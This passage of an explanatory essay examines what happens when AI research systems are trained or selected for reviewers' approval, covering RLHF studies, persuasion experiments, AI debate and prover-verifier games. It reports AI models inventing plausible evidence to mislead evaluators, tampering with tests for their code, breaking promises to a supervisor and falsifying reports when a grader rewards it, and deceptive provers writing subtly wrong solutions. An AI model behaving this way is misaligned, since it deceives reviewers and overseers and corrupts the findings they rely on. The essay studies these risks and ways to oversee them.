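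The choice is less obvious if the laboratory knows only how often the systems are right overall. Suppose each produces 100 findings, of which 60 are true, and the staff act on whatever convinces them. In the earlier example, they accepted 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones from the plain system, and 95% and 60% from the persuasive one. At those rates, they would act on 48 true and 8 false findings from the plain system, or 57 true and 24 false from the persuasive one. If acting on a true finding gains 1 and acting on a false one loses *c*, the totals are 48 − 8*c* and 57 − 24*c*, so the persuasive system is better only if *c* is below 9/16, or about 0.56. A laboratory that follows up each finding with a cheap experiment could reasonably choose the persuasive system, but one that goes straight to a clinical trial should not.

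These numbers apply if the persuasive system makes false findings much more convincing. If it instead persuades with explanations that expose errors, the staff might accept 95% of the true findings and still only 20% of the false ones, which would make it the better choice however much harm a false finding does. The laboratory could test this by secretly adding findings it knows to be false and counting how many the staff accept from each system.

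If accuracy cannot be measured, the answer changes. The laboratory cannot know whether the two systems are equally accurate. It has only the impressions of its staff, who will favour the persuasive system even if it is less accurate. If neither system's training rewarded approval, a clear and convincing argument is some evidence of good work, as it often is with human scientists. But if one system's training did, its persuasiveness is mostly evidence that the training worked. In that case, I expect most careful laboratories would prefer the plain system, accept that they will overlook some true findings, and spend what they can on testing surprising findings.

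## What happens when reviewers' approval is the goal

Training an AI research system on reviewers' judgements changes what it produces, and selecting its outputs by those judgements determines which ones anyone else sees. In both cases, the judgements influence the findings they are supposed to check.

### How approval becomes a target

Developers usually train language models on people's judgements by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect ratings of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, since asking people about every answer would cost too much. The original model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether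 a person with limited time would approve it, and what the reward model predicts. Training the original model uses only the prediction. If raters tend to overlook some kind of mistake, the reward model learns not to penalise it, and the original model can gain reward by making its mistakes resemble the ones raters overlook.

An AI reviewer can replace the human raters. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pairs a system that writes machine learning papers with an AI reviewer trained on the reviews of about 4,200 conference submissions. The writer produced three papers for each reference list, and the reviewer scored them. The researchers trained the writer to favour the highest-scoring paper over the lowest, then repeated the process with new papers. To save time, they had the writer make up its experimental results. The score could still reflect a good idea or a sensible experimental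 design, but not whether the reported results were true.

This training raised the average score only from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10. Selection had a much larger effect. When the writer produced 100 papers and the team kept the one its AI reviewer scored highest, the average reached 7.02, which was 1.3 points above the 5.69 that the same reviewer gave accepted human papers. Three experienced human reviewers then each read ten of the selected papers and gave them 4.8 on average, which was 1.6 points below the 6.4 for papers accepted at the conference. The human reviewers did not score any unselected papers, so some of the rise to 7.02 may have been real improvement.

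Weng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated. To test for this, they trained a second AI reviewer on separate reviews, and it gave the unselected papers 5.29, compared with the first reviewer's 5.36. They consider this evidence of real research skill. But the second reviewer was built on the same language model and trained on reviews from the same conference, so it may well have had the same flaws.

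Selection can magnify a reviewer's errors without any training. Suppose that a score is the sum of a paper's merit and the reviewer's error, that the two are unrelated, and that both follow a bell curve. If the best-scoring paper is *s* points above average, its expected merit is above average by

$$s \times \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where σ<sub>m</sub> and σ<sub>e</sub> are the standard deviations of merit and error. If both are 1 point, the best of 100 papers will score about 3.5 points above average, and half of that will be merit. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the winner will score about 5.6 points above average, but only 1.1 points of that will be merit. A less reliable reviewer thus produces more impressive winners that are actually worse.

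Developers can also select among versions of a whole system. Yamada and colleagues used their AI reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist and found that scores rose with newer language models and more computing power per paper. People chose the three workshop papers, checking that each fitted the topic, had working code and was correctly formatted. In ScientistTwo, by contrast, a draft has to pass the AI reviewer.

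Acceptance by human reviewers can also become a target if a company uses it to demonstrate success. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, three of four papers by Carl, a system built by Autoscience Institute, passed double-blind review for an AI conference, with varying degrees of human contribution. Even if Carl isn't trained on reviewers' scores, a company that announces acceptances has a reason to develop systems that produce whatever reviewers accept. The computer scientist Nihar Shah told Undark that journals and conferences should audit the logs and code behind AI research, which would make acceptance depend on more than the text.

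### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. To judge the answers, the team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

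For the passages, the team tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False acceptance rate, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
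|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with general ratings. With task-specific ratings, the evaluators were wrong more than 50% of the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin.

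The evaluators tried at least as hard on the programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the passage task, the model already invented evidence before RLHF, but afterwards the invented evidence was more plausible and the model's arguments were no longer self-contradictory. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model got more answers right and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was the choice of reward rather than the training method.

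Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance here.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the study and found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which in roughly 87% of cases left too little for the model to determine the right answer. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could not have recognised the right answer. Persuasive writing was therefore almost the only way for the model to earn more reward.

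Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step. With these changes, training against a general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming result.

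In a reply included in the same post, Wen's team says that cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time cannot check long references either. The original paper did not mention this choice.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people. But the flawed set-up resembles peer review in that a referee who reads a paper without seeing its data is in much the same position as a reward model that scores an argument without access to the story. If referees' approval became the reward, Wen's original result might be a better guide to the outcome than the corrected one. The corrected run also suggests that showing referees the data could help, because training for approval improved accuracy once the judge could see the evidence.

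Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. Flattery is a familiar form of the problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The paper also cites an analysis of human preference data in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. This fits Bisht and colleagues' argument that such training pulls models towards what their raters already believe.

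### Why a confident tone wins approval

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters also reward assertiveness. The researchers instructed language models to answer some requests authoritatively and others cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, another marked their errors, and a third rated their assertiveness. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves.

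The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. In a related test, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did.

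Some evidence suggests that training passes this bias on to models. Llama 2, trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, since the models differed in other ways too. If the effect is real, an AI research system trained on similar ratings would learn to remove caveats from its papers, including those that show a reviewer where to look for problems.

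### Models that adapt to the grader

The models in these experiments may simply have picked up habits that raters liked. A more capable model might work out what its reviewer rewards and adapt to it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader (the process that scores the model's output) rewards the intended behaviour.

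The team therefore put the grader and the developers in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred, for example, double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If *R* is the share of programs with mostly double quotation marks, the measure is

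$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers double}) - R(\text{grader prefers single})$$

where the leadership always prefers the opposite. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of training, all without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more strongly with the grader as training went on. Their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

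They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the task. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the grader in the documents rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

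Learning to cheat on one kind of task seems to strengthen a model's tendency to favour what the grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to tamper with the tests for its code. On a choice between two coding styles unrelated to the tampering, this version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

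The evidence for growth during training comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The graders were automated, so the study doesn't show how a model would treat a human referee. But it suggests that a system's honesty can depend on who is judging it. A system like the late version of o3 might disclose its failed experiments to reviewers who reward disclosure and omit them for reviewers who prefer a clean result. A good record with the first kind of reviewer would be weak evidence of how it treats the second. Rewarding honesty should help, but only where reviewers can tell whether a system has been honest.

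### Experiments on persuasion itself

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a language model can persuade people of true and false claims. People took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

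Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but its advantage was about three times as large for wrong answers.

By the ratio rule explained earlier, agreement with Claude was weaker evidence that an answer was right than agreement with a human persuader. People accepted right answers about 1.9 times as often as wrong ones when Claude argued for them, and about 2.4 times as often when a human did. If a persuader argues for the right answer half the time, 66% of the answers people accept from Claude will be right, compared with 71% from a human. People might have chosen some of these answers without any persuasion, so the figures do not measure the effect of the arguments alone.

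The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities ran much larger experiments on political opinions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes conversations in which 19 models tried to persuade more than 76,000 people on 707 issues. The researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. The best predictor of success was how many checkable factual claims a model made, and telling models to emphasise facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade.

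Some of the models had extra training that rewarded persuasion, which makes the study unusually relevant to AI research systems. This training made a small open model at least as persuasive as much larger ones. But both the training and instructions to focus on information made models less accurate. AISI warns that this does not mean false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that states as many facts as possible may run out of reliable ones.

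### Do the models persuade with evidence?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford regards these findings as good news. He argues that the models have no special power over people's minds, because they persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. Psychological techniques such as moral reframing worked less well than providing information. Stafford compares language models to books, which people have always been able to fill with lies. He concedes that the models' influence depends on readers trusting what they write, but expects readers to stop trusting models that prove unreliable.

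This fairly describes what the models did, but making factual claims is not the same as providing evidence. AISI counted claims that someone *could* check, and a participant who does not check a claim has only the model's word for it. Stafford notes that models with less accurate claims were neither more nor less persuasive, and that telling models to persuade regardless of the truth did not make them more persuasive. It is reassuring that lying did not help, but accuracy apparently did not help either, which is hard to explain if participants were judging the quality of the evidence.

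The other experiments show more directly what happens when people cannot check. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that banned web searches, quiz takers followed Claude to the wrong answer almost half the time. In Wen's study, a model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of them. The evaluator had the passage, but not enough time to read it all carefully. The statistics looked exactly like evidence, so it was reasonable for the evaluator to treat them that way.

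Stafford's expectation that trust will fall has some support. Claude became less persuasive during the quiz, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people discovering that it was unreliable. But in science, a false finding can take years to discover, and by then the system that produced it may be obsolete. Stafford's argument therefore works for readers who can check the evidence or who soon find out when they were wrong, but many reviewers can do neither.

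### From lay participants to expert reviewers

Expert reviewers should be harder to mislead than quiz takers. They know the field, usually have hours instead of minutes, and can notice a missing control or an implausibly large effect. But their knowledge helps least with surprising findings, where the right answer may contradict what they believe.

Political opinions are an even looser comparison. Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so the AISI study could measure whether people changed their minds but not whether they were right to. People also tend to have firm political loyalties, which may make them harder to persuade than a reviewer with no prior view on a technical claim. We therefore can't infer much about peer review from the size of the effect. The loss of accuracy is more relevant because it happened in the models. An AI research system trained to persuade reviewers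 could also become less accurate, unless reviewers caught enough of its false claims that making them didn't help it win approval.

The most relevant participants were Wen's student programmers and the reviewers of the CycleResearcher papers. The programmers had suitable skills and could run the code, but their false acceptance rate still rose by 18 points. The reviewers gave low scores to papers that an AI reviewer had rated very highly. That is encouraging, but the system had been trained to score well with the AI reviewer. Training on the scores of human experts might have produced papers that they found harder to fault.

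None of these studies trained a system on scientists' approval of research findings and then measured how many false findings the scientists accepted. Such a study could use findings with unpublished replication results, but it would also need enough expert time to train a reward model. That may be why researchers have mostly relied on crowdworkers, students and AI reviewers.

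## Letting AI systems argue against each other before a human judge

The models in these persuasion experiments had no opponent to point out when they defended a wrong answer with invented statistics. Some researchers therefore propose letting AI systems try to convince people, as long as another system is rewarded for exposing their mistakes. The idea matters most in fields without anything like a proof checker. Ding and colleagues argue that AI discoveries deserve trust when a verifier decides what counts as a discovery, and ask what could serve as the verifier where no automatic one exists.

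### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. One wins and the other loses, so each gains by pointing out flaws in the other's case. Developers would train the systems by having copies of one model play each other many times.

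"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska, and the other recommends Bali because it is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one system has no reply that could change the judge's mind. A system that switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through loses, because its first answer did not hold up.

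The judge sees the whole exchange but has to settle only the last point in dispute, which in this example is how long it takes to get a passport. If each system raised its best objection at every turn, the winning answer has survived the strongest attack, and the judge can ignore weaker ones. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

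An analogy with the theory of computation suggests how far debate could reach. Suppose the judge is a program *H* that can only run quick checks. By itself, it can answer only easy questions. If one system may show it a solution, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. With two opposing systems, it can settle whether

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

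The first debater can always win if there is an opening statement *x*<sub>0</sub> about the question *q* such that, whatever the opponent replies (*x*<sub>1</sub>), the first debater has a further answer (*x*<sub>2</sub>), and so on, until the judge *H* is satisfied. With perfect players, debate can settle every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real systems do not play perfectly and people make mistakes that *H* would not, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

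Irving and colleagues tested debate in one small experiment. Two programs with access to an image of a handwritten digit argued for different digits by taking turns revealing single pixels, which they could not falsify. The judge, an image classifier, received only those pixels. It correctly identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six that the debaters chose.

### Narrowing a false claim to one number

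Suppose a system claims that a drug lowered the blood pressure of eight patients by 6 points on average, or 48 points in total. The real falls were 4, 6, 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 and 7, which add up to 32, an average of 4. The judge has time to look up only one patient. In each round, the system splits its total into subtotals for two halves of the group, and a challenger picks the half it disputes.

| Round | Claimant's totals | True totals | Challenger disputes |
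|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients 1–4: 17; patients 5–8: 31 | 17; 15 | Patients 5–8 |
| 2 | Patients 5–6: 4; patients 7–8: 27 | 4; 11 | Patients 7–8 |
| 3 | Patient 7: 4; patient 8: 23 | 4; 7 | Patient 8 |

The judge looks up patient 8, finds 7 instead of 23, and the claimant loses. Splitting the total differently would not have helped the claimant, because a false total must contain at least one false half, and this holds in every round down to a single patient. An honest claimant is safe because every dispute ends at a number the judge can confirm.

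Each round halves the data, so a claim about *n* patients takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* rounds, which is 10 for 1,024 patients and about 20 for a million. The judge only has to check some additions and one record. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers.

The judge's record has to be genuine. If someone fabricated the patient files, this debate would confirm the fabricated average. Similarly, Irving and colleagues argue that two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the result.

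### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried a related game using school maths problems with known answers. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing each one is. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or deceptive. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the deceptive role, for incorrect ones that do so. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

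Training alternates between the two models. The verifier's next round of training includes the solutions that fooled it, so the same trick stops working and the deceptive prover needs a different one. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a math problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the deceptive prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

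The goal is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones from any deceptive prover of the same kind. In the ratio rule from the first section, that means a high *a* and a *b* close to zero.

For comparison, the team trained a prover only to get answers right. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as they did with less optimised ones. The helpful prover achieved about half of the gain in accuracy, and people could judge its solutions as well as they could the original model's. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid it by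 training one model to solve problems and a second to translate the solutions into a checkable form.

Rewarding correctness as well as persuasion seems to have been important. When the team rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds, but people judged the solutions no more accurately. The game also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions, and people caught fewer of these as training went on. Both findings about people come from pilot studies with design flaws.

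Since the game needs known answers, a version for science would have to train on findings that later work had confirmed or refuted. It would then depend on the habit of writing checkable arguments carrying over to new findings. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of problems, so they could not test whether the habit carries over even to harder maths.

### The judge experiments of 2024

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with human judges. The judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

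People who knew only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time. They were right 78% of the time after questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 88% of the time after a debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same three conditions.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. This lowered the AI judges' accuracy when they heard from a single adviser, which is consistent with the argument against persuasion. But it raised their accuracy in debates, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

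These results may depend heavily on the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including maths, logic and science questions, using only AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Even on the reading tasks, giving the judge the text worked better than any debate about it.

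### Scientific claims and judges with prior beliefs

Later experiments were closer to the task of judging findings. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19 when they already had beliefs about them. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 non-experts to judge claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about their subject. In the main test, people picked one of two statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns per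 side, and then picked again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In a separate group that questioned a single adviser, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate corrected some false beliefs but left people not much more accurate than a coin toss. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when small groups voted and confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

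A judge's acceptance is much weaker evidence that a claim is true in this experiment than in Khan's. A judge who is right 88% of the time is about 7 times as likely to pick the true side as the false one. At 57.6%, the judge is only about 1.4 times as likely to do so. Suppose 20 of every 100 findings are true, as in the earlier example, and judges do equally well on true and false ones. Then 65% of the findings they accept will be true at Khan's rate, and 25% at Carro's. The subjects and the judges' beliefs differed between the experiments, but checkable evidence probably explains part of the gap, since Carro's debaters had no hidden text to quote verified passages from.

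Replacing the human judges with AI models gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of these experiments tested scientists judging findings in their own field. Scientists would know more and could ask for better evidence, but they might also hold firmer beliefs about surprising claims.

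Style can sway a judge even when both sides argue their case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique also swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such writing may be smaller. But training a system to win debates would also select for techniques that work.

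### Training with an opponent

Most of these experiments used existing models, although Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard maths problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without an opposing critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Adding a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected a solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

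The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak. In a field without known answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, though a critic may sometimes need more space to explain a real flaw. The paper describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

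*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports encouraging results on programming tasks and puzzles where nothing is hidden from the judge. It also notes that a full safety argument would need more than good verdicts. For example, training would have to lead the systems to argue honestly, and dishonest systems must not be able to win with arguments too tangled for anyone to refute.

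### Flaws that neither side can find

In the blood pressure example, the challenger could add up each half and see which one was false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a claimant breaks a false claim into many parts in such a way that neither system can work out which one is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

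For example, suppose the claimant says that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the challenger knows that the claim is false. The claimant then splits the claim into two statements, that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. One of these statements is false, but nobody can tell which without, in effect, factoring the number. The challenger has to guess which half to dispute, and the range must be halved about 1,000 times to reach a single candidate. If the challenger guesses wrong at any point, it ends up disputing a true statement.

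This undermines the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The claimant doesn't need to know where the flaw is. A long simulation or statistical argument could accidentally contain the same kind of flaw, and an honest challenger would then lose to an equally honest but mistaken claimant.

One reply is to let the challenger attack the conclusion directly. For the prime number, the judge could run the quick test and ignore the claimant's argument. In science, a failed replication can show that a finding is probably wrong even if nobody can locate the error. But this requires a way to test the conclusion without relying on the argument, and debate is most needed where no such test exists.

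The other reply, prover-estimator debate, changes the rules so that the challenger estimates the probability that each part of the argument is correct, instead of picking one part to dispute, and the claimant has to show that an estimate is wrong. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and neither system knows which, the challenger can call each step 99.9% likely to be correct. The claimant cannot identify a step where that is a bad estimate, so it gains nothing from the error being hard to find. Under these rules, an honest system can provably win without much more computing power than its opponent, but the proof only covers arguments whose conclusions do not change with small errors in the probabilities. Some scientific arguments meet this condition, but a long chain in which every step is essential may not.

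In the 2018 scheme, the computation the honest side needs might grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. Their protocols also cover systems that behave partly at random, which the original scheme could not handle.

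### Debaters that make the same mistakes

Irving and colleagues want the two systems to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using copies of one model ensures this, but copies tend to overlook the same things. If both fail to notice that test questions leaked into the training data, neither will tell the judge about the leak.

Judges catch more mistakes when a second system has to argue the opposite side, whichever answer it would choose itself. In some of their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues let an AI adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges who heard only the adviser believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges who also heard an opponent noticed its mistakes far more often, though they also rejected more of its correct answers. The opponent was a copy of the same model, so a model can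 find objections to its own answer when it has to argue against it.

But an opponent can only raise objections that it finds. According to the debate training paper, a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Pairing models from different developers should reduce shared mistakes, but it makes the two sides less evenly matched.

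Carro's experiments with panels of AI judges offer some indirect support for mixing models. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. These experiments tested judges rather than debaters, and none of these studies compared same-model and mixed-model debating pairs on scientific findings.

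### Claims that no short chain of checks can settle

Narrowing a dispute to one record works for averages because two sides who disagree about a total must disagree about at least one of the numbers in it. Many scientific judgements cannot be divided this way. The evidence that a drug causes a rare side effect may consist of 40 weak studies, each with different faults. A challenger can show that any one of them is unreliable, and a judge who rules only on that study might then reject a conclusion that the other 39 support.

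Irving and colleagues suggest that the claimant should summarise all the evidence and state its confidence in each part. The challenger could then attack a weak study only if the claimant had overstated its strength. They are unsure whether this works when the evidence combines in complicated ways, and warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. The judge may also fail to understand the concepts involved. In a formal proof, someone who doesn't know the terms can still check whether one line follows from another, but most arguments in biology or economics are too informal for that.

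Judges could instead reward a system for admitting that a question is too hard to settle, provided that it can defend the admission against its opponent. If judges accept this too easily, systems will say that every question is too hard, but if they never accept it, the systems will have to argue for an answer that neither can support. Debate, like reanalysis, also cannot separate two explanations that predict the same data, though at best the systems could agree on an experiment that would.

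## How a convincing paper can hide a weak result

If two AI systems debate a finished paper, they can't object to experiments that the paper leaves out, because they can't see them. Neither can a human referee. Selective reporting can therefore go undetected in both AI debate and human review, and AI research systems make it easier because they can run hundreds of analyses with little effort.

### The arithmetic of selective reporting

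Researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A single test of an effect that does not exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If someone runs *k* independent tests, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, so

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1 - 0.95^k$$

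| Tests of a nonexistent effect | Chance of at least one "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

An author who runs 20 tests and gets one success can still truthfully write that the effect was significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 hypotheses are true, and that a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. If researchers test each hypothesis once, they get 16 significant results from the true hypotheses and 4 from the false ones, so 80% of their significant results are true. If they test each hypothesis 20 times and report any significant result, they get one for nearly all 20 true hypotheses and for about 51 of the 80 false ones. Only 28% of their reported findings are true, although every paper appears to meet the same standard.

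The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result must have a probability below 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. But a reader who doesn't know there were 20 tests cannot apply the correction.

Different analyses of the same data are not independent, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than in the table. But there are many analyses to try. Just five decisions, such as whom to include and what to adjust for, give 243 combinations if each has three defensible options. Fa and Culjak's two agents reached different conclusions about vitamin D by making such choices differently. A person who needed half a day for each analysis would take about half a year to try all 243 and would probably give up long before then, whereas an AI agent might finish overnight.

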